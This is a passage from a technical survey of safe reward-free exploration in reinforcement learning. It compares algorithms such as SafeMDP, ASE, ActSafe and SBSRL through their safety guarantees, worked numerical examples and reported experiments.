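Xiong and colleagues compared SRF-UCRL with RF-UCRL in an environment with 11 states and 5 actions. They ran each algorithm 100 times for 500 episodes, with τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.005, and after each episode evaluated the policy the planner would produce. The expected violation of SRF-UCRL's policies converged to zero, and their reward converged to the best that a safe policy can achieve. The reward of RF-UCRL's policies converged to the best achievable without the constraint, but their violation did not disappear.

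RF-UCRL has no mechanism for avoiding costs, so the comparison confirms that SRF-UCRL's safety rules work, but not that they work better than other safety rules. It also covers only the output policies, which can be safe even if the exploration phase was harmful. If the experiment used the confidence term from the theory, SRF-UCRL would need about 111 visits to recognise an unsafe state with a cost of 1.

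A separate test, in a grid with 25 states and 4 actions, did compare SUCBVI with other safe algorithms. Over 20,000 episodes, SUCBVI's reward converged to the highest that a policy can earn without ever entering an unsafe state. Three CMDP algorithms, which limit expected cost, converged to policies that occasionally entered unsafe states. These agents had a task reward, but the result shows that whether a limit applies on average or at every step affects the final policy as well as the exploration.

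### When a single failure is fatal

Xiong and colleagues motivate the step-wise limit with robots that must not fall into water and cars that must avoid danger at every moment. Their guarantee, that the average violation tends to zero, is much weaker than these examples require because it assumes that the agent can continue after each violation. If a fall would destroy the robot, it has a better than even chance of being lost within seven crossings, long before it could collect the 132 readings it needs.

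The authors acknowledge that zero violation is impossible for an agent that knows nothing about its environment, as in the example of the two identical buttons. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* requires every policy along the way to be safe, so SRF-UCRL does not meet its standard. SRF-UCRL suits settings where harm is recoverable, such as an overheated motor that shuts down and cools, or where a violation does no damage, as in a simulator.

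Where failures are recoverable, there is a good argument for taking risks early. Wei and colleagues, who study agents with a reward, reason that an agent without known safe actions should quickly try actions that may be unsafe, because what it learns makes most later episodes safer. Their algorithm, LSVI-AE, also estimates costs optimistically and subtracts a penalty from the value of actions that still appear unsafe. The weight of this penalty rises with every violation and never falls, so a run of safe steps can't lead the agent to take more risks again, as it can with the Lagrangian method. The total violation grows like the square root of the number of episodes, and Wei and colleagues prove that this rate is the best possible in their setting.

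An agent without a safe policy could also look for one first and explore afterwards. A version of PF-CSTRL in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* does this for limits on the expected cost of a step. Its first phase is unprotected and runs two learning algorithms against each other. One puts more weight on the constraints that recent policies have come closest to breaking or broken by the most, and the other looks for a policy with a low weighted cost. The phase ends when the observed costs are far enough below the limits to rule out chance. An even mixture of all the policies run so far then becomes the baseline.

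With a limit of 0.05 on the expected cost of each step in the corridor, the bound on this first phase is on the order of 390 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A limit on expected cost is also weaker than the limit Xiong and colleagues use.

A little prior knowledge would help SRF-UCRL. If the designer knows that the pit is unsafe and that moving right from cell 3 may lead there, the agent can start with both facts in its sets. The proofs still hold because both facts are true. The agent then rules out the crossing from the first episode, without having to fall into the pit first.

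## Starting from states known to be safe

SRF-UCRL has to enter an unsafe state many times before it learns to avoid it. An agent that would not survive its first failure needs to know, before entering a state, that the state is safe and that it can get out again. Moldovan and Abbeel based their method on the ability to return. Later methods add a safe seed, a set of states known to be safe before exploration starts, and extend it step by step.

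### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The usual exploration guarantees assume ergodicity because they require the agent to be able to revisit states. If an agent can leave every state, it loses only the time it takes to come back after a bad choice. In an environment with traps, the agent heads for the largest bonus, falls into the first trap on the way, and never collects the remaining bonuses. Moldovan and Abbeel compare this with a skier who goes down into a valley that has no lift.

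Exploring without preserving a way back therefore reduces coverage as well as safety. Moldovan and Abbeel showed this in random grids whose squares have heights from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but can climb only one level at a time. When it enters a square, it sees the heights of the neighbouring squares. In grids of up to 40 by 40 squares, agents that had to preserve a way back uncovered a larger share of the map than agents without this constraint.

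A guaranteed return is too much to ask of most real systems, which always have some small chance of breaking. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require only that the agent can return with probability δ, the safety level. (In sample-complexity results, by contrast, δ is the allowed probability of failure.) The agent holds a belief, which is a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. It leaves its home state s₀ under an outbound policy π_o, and at a random recall time T it switches to a return policy π_r. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

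Pr(π_r leads from s_T back to s₀) ≥ δ.

The probability covers the agent's uncertainty about the environment, chance events on the way out and back, and the recall time. For a helicopter learning to fly, δ = 0.98 means it can land safely with probability 0.98 whenever someone ends the experiment.

Three simpler definitions fail:

- Labelling states or actions as safe is not enough, because an action with a small risk may be acceptable once but not a hundred times. Safety then depends on the whole policy.
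- It is also not enough that every possible environment has some way back. Suppose two paths lead away from a ledge and one is a trap, but the agent does not know which. A way back certainly exists, yet the agent has only an even chance of choosing it.
- Planning with average transition probabilities can hide a danger. Suppose the way back includes a step that is too high to climb with probability 0.2. In the average model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get back. In reality, a step that is too high stays too high, and the chance of return is 0.8.

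### A cautious estimate of the way back

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by constructing an exploration problem from 3SAT, a standard problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies a given logical formula. Each assignment becomes one possible environment, and the agent can get home only in environments whose assignment satisfies the formula. An algorithm that quickly decided whether a safe policy exists could therefore be used to solve 3SAT quickly.

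Their algorithm replaces the exact probability of return with a lower bound that is easier to compute. It plans in the average model but subtracts a penalty for each action whose outcome is uncertain:

penalty(s,a) = Σ_s′ E[max(0, p(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a))].

Here P is the unknown transition probability and p is its average under the belief. For the step that may be too high, the penalty is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt. The expected number of attempts under the average model is 1.25, so the total penalty is 0.4 and the estimated chance of return is 0.6. The true chance is 0.8, so the estimated risk of failure is twice the true risk. Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor of two in one of their grids. An agent with a safety level of 0.7 would refuse this step, although the true chance of return meets that level.

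The algorithm first finds the return policy with the highest penalised chance of getting back from each state, which is an ordinary planning problem. It then solves a CMDP to find the outbound policy that collects the largest exploration bonus while keeping the penalised chance of return at or above δ. The outbound policy may also collect a task reward, but the constraint does not depend on it, so setting the reward to zero leaves the safety guarantee unchanged.

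In their second experiment, Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover on 2 square kilometres of Martian terrain, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only those of up to 5 degrees. It started with a rough height map from orbit and could measure nearby heights more accurately. The table shows how much each version reduced the map's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, in 15,000 steps.

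| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. A rover with δ = 0.98 that used the average model without penalties did no better. Among the versions with penalties, those that accepted more risk explored more, but the results come from a single stretch of terrain, where a safety level of 1 was impossible.

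The agent replans after every step, so the safety level applies to each plan and not to the whole exploration phase. Small risks add up over that phase. The method also requires a known rule that links what the agent can observe, such as heights, to where its actions lead.

### SafeMDP: judging a state before entering it

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause combine returnability with a limit on every state. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, applies to environments with finitely many states, where the agent knows in advance exactly which state each action will lead to. This avoids Moldovan and Abbeel's objection to labelling states as safe, because an action that always has the same result does not become riskier with repetition.

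The agent does not know which states are safe. Let g(s) = τ − c(s) be how far a state's cost is below the limit τ, which here applies to each state separately. A state is safe if g(s) is at least 0. The agent gets a noisy measurement of g when it visits a state, and has to infer g for states it has not visited.

It does this with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A Gaussian process gives every state an estimated value and a standard deviation. Its kernel k(s,s′) specifies how strongly the values of two states vary together, so a measurement in one state also narrows the estimate for similar states. With measurements y and noise variance ν, the mean and variance for state s are

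mean(s) = k(s)ᵀ(K + νI)⁻¹y,

variance(s) = k(s,s) − k(s)ᵀ(K + νI)⁻¹k(s).

The vector k(s) contains the kernel values between s and the measured states, K contains the kernel values between each pair of measured states, and I is the identity matrix.

For example, an agent might explore a row of cells whose safety values each have a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 4. The covariance between neighbours is 3.88 and the noise variance is 0.16. The agent measures 3.4 in cell 1. Its estimate for cell 1 becomes 3.27, with a standard deviation of 0.39. Its estimate for cell 2, which it has never visited, becomes 3.17, with a standard deviation of 0.62. An interval of two standard deviations either side of the estimate runs from 2.5 to 4.1 for cell 1 and from 1.9 to 4.4 for cell 2.

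SafeMDP's proof also uses a second smoothness assumption, Lipschitz continuity. The safety values of two states may differ by at most L times the distance d between them, and the designer must know L. If l(s′) is the lower end of the interval for a safe state s′, the agent certifies a state s when

l(s′) − L·d(s,s′) ≥ 0.

The reason is that the true value g(s′) is at least l(s′), and g(s) is at least g(s′) − L·d(s,s′).

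Suppose L is 1 per cell. The lower bound of 2.5 in cell 1 guarantees at least 1.5 in cell 2 and 0.5 in cell 3, so the agent can certify both. It guarantees only −0.5 in cell 4, so that cell stays uncertified. A lower bound of 0.8 guarantees only −0.2 in an adjacent cell, so the agent can't use it to certify any neighbour, even one that is safe.

The certificates are reliable only if the assumptions hold. If cell 2 were a pit with a value of −5, its value would differ from cell 1's by more than 7, but the assumed L limits the difference to 1, so the agent would wrongly certify cell 2 as safe and drive into the pit.

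### How the safe set grows

A state with an acceptable safety value can still be out of reach or impossible to leave. Turchetta and colleagues therefore define three operators on a set of safe states S.

- The safe operator adds every state that the agent could certify from S if it knew the safety values in S to within ε.
- The reachable operator adds every state that is one action away from S.
- The returnable operator finds the states from which the agent can get back to S, in any number of steps, by passing only through states it could certify.

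A state joins the safe set only if it passes all three tests. Repeating the expansion until the set stops growing produces R_ε, the largest set of states that an agent can safely reach and certify by smoothness when its measurements are accurate to within ε. With exact measurements, the same procedure gives the slightly larger set R₀.

SafeMDP carries out this expansion with estimated safety values:

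1. The agent updates the interval for each state and intersects it with all earlier intervals, so a certified state never loses its status.
2. It certifies states by their lower bounds and keeps those that it can reach from the previous safe set and return from.
3. It looks for expanders. These are safe states where a measurement at the upper end of the interval would certify at least one new state.
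4. It picks the expander with the widest interval, drives there by the shortest path through the safe set, and takes a measurement.

Exploration ends when no expanders remain or when every remaining expander's interval is narrower than ε. The seed can be as small as one safe state with an action that leads back to it. If the seed contains several states, safe paths must connect them in both directions.

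With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is again the allowed probability of failure, the agent never enters an unsafe state, and its final safe set contains all of R_ε and nothing outside R₀. The proof shows that the agent cannot stall. As long as part of R_ε is missing, the current safe set contains a state that could certify something new. The agent keeps measuring such expanders until their intervals are narrower than ε, and by then it must have certified at least one more state. Since the safe set cannot outgrow R₀, the process ends after finitely many measurements. Their number t satisfies

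t/(β_t·I_t) ≥ C·|R₀|/ε²,

where C depends on the noise, β_t sets the width of the intervals, and I_t is the most information that t measurements can provide about the safety function. For many common kernels I_t grows more slowly than t. A safety function that can change quickly from state to state makes I_t larger, so the agent needs more measurements.

SafeMDP never uses a task reward, so it suits reward-free exploration without modification. SWEET and SRF-UCRL collect data to learn the transition probabilities, while SafeMDP assumes known transitions and collects data only to learn which states the agent can safely visit. Because the transitions are known, a planner given a reward function can compute the best policy within the certified set without further exploration. The agent also need not visit every state, and it can ignore the interior of the safe set once no measurement there would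 extend the boundary.

### Three ways to lose coverage

The guarantee of complete exploration refers only to R_ε, which can be much smaller than the set of all safe states.

Some safe regions lie beyond unsafe ones. If a ravine separates two plateaus, an agent that starts on one cannot safely walk to the other, however accurately it measures. A second safe seed on the far plateau would let an agent explore there. An action that carries the agent across in one move, such as a jump, could also help if the agent can use smoothness to certify that the landing place is safe.

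SafeMDP avoids states from which the agent cannot return. For example, a rover may be able to drive into a valley and operate safely at the bottom, but SafeMDP leaves the valley unexplored if the rover cannot climb out. This restriction makes sense during exploration, when the agent still has other places to visit, but it may be too strict for the later task. A rover on its last assignment could reasonably end it in the valley, but it would know little about the valley beyond the parts it could certify as safe from the rim.

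The smoothness margin also excludes some states that are safe and easy to reach. In the following row of cells, every value is safe and neighbouring values differ by at most 1.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True safety value | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

An agent that starts in cell 1 can certify cells 2 and 3 but never the other half of the row, even though every cell is safe. To certify cell 4, it would need a value of at least 3 in cell 1, 2 in cell 2 or 1 in cell 3. Repeated measurements do not help, because the true values are too low. Once the upper bound in cell 3 falls below 1, that cell is no longer an expander.

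This loss depends on the length of the grid cells. With cells half as long, L would be 0.5 per step, and the value of 0.9 in cell 3 would be enough to certify the next half-cell as safe. If the value there is similar, the agent can continue to cell 4 and beyond. A sensor that measures neighbouring cells without entering them would also reduce the loss.

Finer grids also reduce the extra margin needed to certify the ground between grid points. A certificate for a grid point covers only that point, so *A Hough transform approach to safety-aware scalar field mapping using Gaussian Processes* (2026) adds a further Lipschitz margin to certify a continuous area. On a square grid with points 1 metre apart, a location can be up to 0.71 metres from the nearest grid point, so certifying the whole area requires an extra margin of 0.71L, where L is the Lipschitz constant per metre.

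### SafeMDP on Mars

The simulated rover from the first section moved up, down, left or right on a grid of 1-metre squares. A real rover of this type can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees. Turchetta and colleagues set the limit at 25 degrees, which leaves a margin of 11 centimetres of height per horizontal metre. The area contained the crater, which the rover could enter but not leave, and a hill too steep to climb.

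Here safety depends on the direction of travel, since the rover may drive down a slope that it cannot climb. SafeMDP can handle this by adding an extra state for each action, which the agent passes through on the way to the next state. The safety value of this extra state describes the action. The rover models heights with a Gaussian process and computes the safety of each move from the difference in height between its start and end.

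Each method ran for 525 iterations or until it attempted an unsafe action.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater |
| Without the returnability check | Soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
| Without the safety limit | Crossed the crater's rim and eventually attempted an unsafe move |
| Without expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
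| Random actions | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

The version without expanders always measured the most uncertain safe move, whether or not doing so could enlarge the safe set. The choice of where to measure can therefore affect coverage as much as the safety rules do. SafeMDP itself left out some safe moves near the crater because it lacked the data to certify them.

The experiment does not test the theorem's guarantee, because its settings were far less cautious than the proof requires. The proof sets β_t = 2B + 300·I_t·log³(t/δ), where B bounds how irregular the safety function may be. At iteration 525 with δ = 0.05, β_t is over 230,000 even if I_t is only 1, so the intervals extend more than 480 standard deviations from the mean. Turchetta and colleagues used β = 2, or 1.4 standard deviations. They also certified moves directly from the Gaussian process and used the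 Lipschitz constant only to find expanders. In the row of cells, the direct method gives cell 2 a lower bound of 1.9, while the Lipschitz rule gives 1.5.

Like Moldovan and Abbeel's, these settings are meant to ensure safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run. Turchetta and colleagues also tuned the kernel to achieve both safety and good exploration at a resolution of 1 metre. The results show that the method can work well with suitable settings, but an agent in unfamiliar terrain would need the right settings before it had any data.

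SafeMDP also assumes that safety values stay constant. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018) extends the reachability and returnability tests to safety values that change over time.

### Expanding the safe set first, seeking reward later

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) extends SafeMDP to agents that have a task. Its algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the safe set using SafeMDP's tests and expanders, then maximises reward within it. Once the set is fixed, the agent can ignore any remaining uncertainty about safety. The second stage treats uncertain rewards optimistically, so the agent still explores promising states inside the set.

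Only the second stage needs the reward, so the agent can complete the safe expansion before anyone has set a task, and the planner can take over once the reward is known. Wachi and Sui's bound for the expansion includes the steps the agent takes between measurements, which SafeMDP's bound leaves out. Including them multiplies the bound by the environment's diameter, the expected travel time between the two states that are furthest apart.

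Full expansion is wasteful if the agent already has a task, so Wachi and Sui add an early-stopping test called ES². The agent assumes that every uncertain state is safe and has the highest plausible reward, and that every certified state has the lowest. If the best plan under these assumptions stays within the certified set, further expansion cannot improve the result. A variant, P-ES², weights each uncertain state by its probability of being safe. It usually stops sooner but has no guarantee of near-optimal reward.

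Wachi and Sui compared these versions on a 40-by-30 grid of Martian terrain. They scaled rewards so that an agent that knew all rewards and safety values from the start scored 1.

| Algorithm | Reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 |
| SNO-MDP with full expansion | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

None of the algorithms took an unsafe action. SafeMDP scored lowest because it does not optimize for reward. The difference between 0.49 and 0.78 comes from the time SNO-MDP spent certifying places the task did not require.

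An agent without a reward cannot use ES², because the later reward might lie in any state the agent has not yet certified. It therefore has to complete the expansion, which takes more time but loses no reward. If the designer knows that the later reward will come from a short list, the agent could run the test for each reward on the list and stop once every test passes.

### Random transitions

Rovers skid and objects slide, so an agent may not be able to predict the result of an action. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends this line of work to random transitions whose probabilities the agent knows. As in SafeMDP, the agent does not know the safety values and estimates them with a Gaussian process.

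Shinde and colleagues adapt the tests for reaching a state and returning from it. The agent must have a guaranteed way back that passes only through states with acceptable safety values. On the way to a new state, it must also stay among safe states that have such a way back, whatever the random outcomes of its actions. In every state of the safe seed, the agent must have an action that is certain not to violate safety.

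These rules exclude any action that could have an unsafe result. The agent in the corridor may therefore never attempt the crossing, which leaves it with no safe way to reach cells 4 to 6, even though those cells are safe.

In this goal-directed method, a separate exploration algorithm proposes states to visit, and the safe explorer works out how to reach them or what it must measure first. This also suits an agent without a reward, because an uncertainty bonus could generate the proposals. Shinde and colleagues still assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* treats learning the environment's dynamics and enlarging the safe zone as a single task.

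### Analogies instead of smoothness

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) presents Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), an algorithm for agents that do not know the transition probabilities. The agent learns about a risky action by practising a similar one that it knows to be safe, just as a person who wants to walk a tightrope between two towers can practise on a rope just above the ground. The two ropes are far apart and differ greatly in danger, but they respond to a step in the same way.

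The designer supplies two functions. The first, α, matches the possible results of one action with those of another, for example a fall from the high rope with a fall from the low one. The second, D, limits how much the probabilities of matched results may differ:

Σ_s′ |P(s′|s,a) − P(α(s′)|s̃,ã)| ≤ D.

The sum is over all possible next states, and s̃ and ã are the state and action the agent practises with. An analogy can link states that are far apart, whereas smoothness assumptions usually relate nearby states.

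Suppose the corridor also had a practice crossing near the start, just as slippery as the real one but over a shallow, harmless hollow. If the designer declares the two crossings analogous with D = 0, the agent can use the practice crossing for all 860 attempts described in the first section. It would still slip about 86 times, but never into the pit.

ASE would still exclude the real crossing, because it accepts only actions that can never lead to harm. Roderick and colleagues require this because even a small constant risk at every step makes a dangerous action certain in the long run. Their guarantee holds for arbitrarily long exploration with probability at least 1 − δ. A planner with a less strict limit could still use the estimate from the practice crossing. SRF-UCRL could get that estimate only from real falls.

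The guarantee depends on several further assumptions:

- The agent knows which actions are immediately dangerous, but has to learn which ones lead to danger later. In ASE, a negative reward marks an action as dangerous. Without a task reward, a known cost function can serve the same purpose.
- It starts with a safe seed within which it can travel freely.
- Every transition that is possible at all has at least some known probability p_min. Otherwise, no finite number of attempts could rule out a rare disaster. With p_min = 0.1, an agent that has not seen a particular result in 44 attempts can exclude it with 99 per cent confidence.
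- Whenever a new action is safe to add, each action on some route back from it has a close enough analogue in the current safe set, with D at most p_min/4. A possible result then has a probability of at least ¾·p_min in the analogue, so the agent can detect it by practising there.

Requiring analogues along the return route limits coverage much as SafeMDP's smoothness margin does. A safe area stays unexplored if it resembles nothing the agent has already practised. Roderick and colleagues also exclude "safe islands", regions the agent could enter safely but not leave, even if staying there would do no harm.

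They tested ASE in two environments with random transitions. One was a grid with five islands surrounded by dangerous squares, where the agent could jump between islands. The other was a platform game with surfaces of sand, ice and concrete, where a bad jump could make a fall unavoidable several steps before it happened. In the game, an action on one patch of ice was analogous to the same action on another patch, but not to an action on sand. ASE and the other safe algorithms never reached an unsafe state in either environment. Three algorithms that used the analogies but had no safety rules reached between 85 and 5,016 unsafe states on average in the grid, and between 83 and 768 in the game.

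ASE also uses its task reward to decide where to expand the safe set. It works out the best route under favourable assumptions and practises only the actions needed to certify that the route is safe. As a result, it made far fewer poor choices than the other safe algorithms before settling on a good policy. An agent without a reward has no such route, so it would have to use the undirected version that Roderick and colleagues included for comparison, which expands the safe set in every direction.

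## Exploring with a cautious model when the dynamics are unknown

SafeMDP can extend its set of safe states because the agent already knows where each action leads. A robot on an unfamiliar surface does not know this. It can learn a model of its dynamics, the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action, but must rely on that model before it is accurate. Cautious model-based methods therefore track how wrong the model could be.

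### One model, two uses

Suppose the corridor agent has attempted the crossing 100 times and fallen 10 times. Any fall probability from about 0.04 to 0.16 is then plausible. The agent pessimistically assumes 0.16 when it checks a policy against the limit τ. With τ = 0.05, it may attempt the crossing in 31 per cent of its episodes, although the true probability of 0.1 would allow 50 per cent.

The agent is optimistic when it chooses where to gather data, and goes where the model is least certain. Here that is the crossing, so it uses its whole allowance there. After 860 attempts, the data have narrowed the plausible range to between 0.08 and 0.12, which makes the agent's pessimism less restrictive and raises the allowance to 42 per cent.

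SWEET combines optimism and pessimism in the same way, but for environments with finitely many states or a low-rank structure. With continuous states and actions, the agent has to infer the effect of one action from the effects of similar ones.

### Growing a set of safe policies

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) introduces ActSafe, an algorithm for continuous states and actions. The next state is f(s,a) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_w. The agent knows the cost function but not f. The limit τ applies to an episode's expected total cost, as in SWEET.

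The agent starts with a safe seed S₀, which here contains policies instead of states. One policy is enough if its expected cost is at most τ, and it could come from a simulator or from demonstrations. The agent must also know the Lipschitz constants L_f and L_c, which limit how fast the dynamics and the cost can change, and a bound on how irregular f may be.

From its data the agent fits a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate μ_n and a standard deviation σ_n for every coordinate of the next state. After episode n, a model f is plausible if

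|f_j(s,a) − μ_{n,j}(s,a)| ≤ β_n·σ_{n,j}(s,a)

for every state, action and coordinate j. The Gaussian process is calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics satisfy this condition after every episode. The factor β_n makes the intervals wide enough for that. Let M_n be the set of models that have remained plausible so far. The pessimistic cost of a policy is its expected cost under the worst of them:

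P_n(π) = max_{f∈M_n} C(π,f).

A new policy π joins the safe set S_n if the set already contains a policy π′ with

P_n(π′) + D(π,π′) ≤ τ.

The distance D limits how much more π could cost than π′. If u_t is the difference between the two policies' actions in state s_t, and c_max is the largest cost of a step, then

D(π,π′) = E[ Σ_t ( min{L_c·u_t, 2c_max} + H·c_max·min{L_f·u_t/σ_w, 1} ) ],

where the average is over episodes in which the agent follows π′. The first term covers the immediate effect of a different action on cost. The second covers its effect on later states.

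The safety proof follows from this rule. If the Gaussian process is calibrated, the true dynamics are in M_n, so the true cost of π′ is at most P_n(π′). The true cost of π exceeds that of π′ by at most D. Each policy that joins is therefore safe if the earlier ones were. Since the seed is safe by assumption, every policy that joins is safe by induction.

D is very conservative. With ten steps per episode, c_max, L_f and L_c all equal to 1, and σ_w = 0.1, changing every action by 0.001 already gives D = 1.01. If τ is 1 and the seed policy has zero constraint cost, one expansion can change the actions by slightly less than 0.001. Cutting the noise to a tenth cuts the permitted change to about a tenth, because D relies on noise to make the two policies' next states overlap. The agent also cannot compute D exactly, since the average depends on the true dynamics.

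### A first stage without a reward

In ActSafe's first stage, the agent has no task reward. It chooses the safe policy that promises to pass through the most uncertainty:

π_n = argmax_{π∈S_n} max_{f∈M_n} E[ Σ_t ‖σ_{n−1}(s_t,π(s_t))‖ ].

This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it shrinks with data, so the agent does not seek out noise that it could never learn to predict. The inner maximum makes the planning optimistic, because the agent plans with the plausible model under which the policy would encounter the most uncertainty. It runs the policy for one episode, updates the Gaussian process and the safe set, and chooses a new policy. After n* episodes, it receives a reward and enters the second stage.

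An agent that already has a reward can get stuck if it skips the first stage and looks for the best policy in the current safe set. The best safe policy may lie outside that set, and the search may not collect the data needed to admit it. Reducing uncertainty everywhere in the set lowers the pessimistic costs, which allows new policies to enter.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent runs during the exploration phase has an expected cost of at most τ. Because the bound is on expected cost, a single episode can still be harmful, as with SWEET.

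The second part concerns what the agent can achieve afterwards. It compares the final policy only with policies that the agent could certify in m expansions if it knew costs to within ε. This reachable set starts with R₀ = S₀ and grows by the rule

R_m = R_{m−1} ∪ { π : C(π′) + D(π,π′) ≤ τ − ε for some π′ in R_{m−1} }.

Let n* be the smallest number of episodes for which

n*/(γ_{n*}·β_{n*}⁴) ≥ (m+1)·H⁶·K/ε².

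Here γ_n is the most information that n episodes can provide about the dynamics, and K collects constants such as the largest reward and the number of state dimensions. From episode n* on, the policy in the safe set with the best worst-case reward is within ε of the best policy in R_m. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies the right-hand side by 64, apart from any change in the constants.

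A simplified example shows how much the reachable set can leave out. Suppose a single number x describes each policy, its cost is 0.2 + 0.5x, and D is twice the difference in x. The seed is x = 0, with τ = 1 and ε = 0.1. One expansion reaches x = 0.35, two reach 0.61, and ten reach 1.32. More expansions approach 1.4 but never pass it, although every policy up to 1.6 is safe. If the cost rises above the limit beyond 1.6 and falls again at x = 3, the safe policies on the far side can remain out of reach no matter how many expansions are made. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover those policies, even if one of them is by far the best.

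SWEET does not have this gap because its agent can in effect mix costly policies with safe ones. ActSafe's policies choose one fixed action in each state, and each newly certified policy must resemble an earlier one. The expected-cost limit alone would allow an ActSafe agent to occasionally run a policy unlike the earlier ones.

Within the reachable set, the result is fully reward-free. The theorem refers to one reward function, but the proof bounds the model's error for any reward of limited size, so the planner can use the same data for every such reward. It can also use the data with a stricter cost limit, or with a second cost function added to the original. A looser limit might require policies about which the agent has learned little.

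### Ten episodes with Gaussian processes

The theorem's algorithm is hard to run because nobody can list all policies in a continuous space. The practical version drops the distance rule and checks directly whether each candidate's highest cost under any currently plausible model is at most τ. A policy can pass this test without resembling any certified policy, so the resulting set need not be a subset of S_n, although As and colleagues describe it as one. Such a policy is still safe if the Gaussian process is calibrated, because the true dynamics are then among the models in the test. However, the test may reject every policy at first, including the seed.

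The experiments with Gaussian processes used two simulated tasks. In Pendulum, the agent incurred a cost when the pendulum turned faster than 6 radians per second, and τ was 0. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, it incurred a cost when the cart moved more than 0.5 from the centre, and τ was 0.75. The agents explored for ten episodes without a reward. They then received the task of swinging the pole upright and planned with the model they had learned.

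ActSafe incurred no safety cost during exploration in either task. A version of ActSafe that relied on the model's average prediction did, as did OPAX, which explores where its model is uncertain, without a safety limit. Both later earned more reward than ActSafe, so pessimism reduced ActSafe's reward. In Pendulum, ActSafe and OPAX both covered the state space well, but only ActSafe stayed inside the safety boundary.

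These results support using pessimism, but they do not test the theorem's expansion rule. With τ = 0, that rule would admit no policy that behaves differently from the seed, because any difference in actions makes D positive. The experiment also replaced the worst plausible model with the most costly of a finite number of simulated trajectories, and the strict limit with a large penalty for exceeding it.

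### From Gaussian processes to neural networks

Gaussian processes become slow with large data sets and do not handle camera images well. For vision tasks, ActSafe uses an ensemble of neural networks that predict how the environment will change. The agent uses disagreement among the networks as a measure of its model's uncertainty. It adds λ times the disagreement to the cost of each step, and in the first stage it also uses the disagreement as its exploration reward.

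Networks with random initial weights can't predict which actions are safe, so the agent begins with a warm-up of 200,000 steps during which nothing enforces the safety limit. In Safety-Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, an episode has 1,000 steps and the limit is an expected total cost of 25. The warm-up therefore lasts 200 episodes, or 4 per cent of the 5 million training steps. As and colleagues compare this to collecting initial data under supervision. The method would offer no protection if the robot could destroy itself during the warm-up.

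After the warm-up, ActSafe exceeded the limit much less than LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag and CPO, and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. In three versions with sparse rewards, which give the agent little guidance, starting with uncertainty-driven exploration led to far better results than following the reward from the start. ActSafe broke the limit once in these three tasks.

Restricting where an agent can go can also make exploration more efficient. In a CartPole task with sparse rewards, a million steps of exploration were enough for ActSafe, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. ActSafe had less of the environment to explore, and the reward was in the part it was allowed to enter. An agent that does not yet know its task cannot assume that the reward will be in the permitted part.

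The practical version loses both parts of the theorem:

- The warm-up takes the place of the safe seed, so safety does not hold from the first episode.
- Nobody has shown that the ensemble is calibrated. All its networks may agree on a wrong prediction in a region without data, and the penalty is then too small.
- The designer tunes λ by experiment. A suitable value would make the estimated cost pessimistic, but nothing guarantees that the chosen value does.
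- The optimiser, LBSGD, keeps every intermediate policy within the estimated limit only if its estimates of costs and gradients are unbiased. ActSafe cannot formally meet this condition.
- The guarantee of near-optimal reward goes too, because its proof depends on calibrated intervals and an exact search over policies.

Each safeguard still helped in practice. When a Lagrangian method replaced LBSGD, the agent did not stay within the limit throughout training, even with the same initial data. In another test, agents explored a simulated environment for 300,000 steps and then moved to one with different motor gearing and floor damping. Versions without LBSGD and pessimism did not always make the change safely.

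### Two ways to approximate the worst case

The worst plausible model is the hardest part of ActSafe to compute. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a finite number of models. Its algorithm, SBSRL, draws M complete dynamics functions from a Gaussian process before exploration and requires every policy to be safe under all of them. As data come in, it clips each sampled function to the range that is still plausible.

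For the proof, M must be so large that at least one sample probably lies within a distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. The limit then becomes τ − Δ_ζ, where the margin Δ_ζ covers the remaining difference:

Δ_ζ = ζ·√d·H²·c_max/σ_w.

Here d is the number of state dimensions. With d = 2, H = 10, c_max = 1 and σ_w = 0.1, a margin of 0.1 requires a sample within about 0.00007 of the truth. The sufficient number of samples is

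M ≥ log(δ)/log(1 − exp(−d·(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))),

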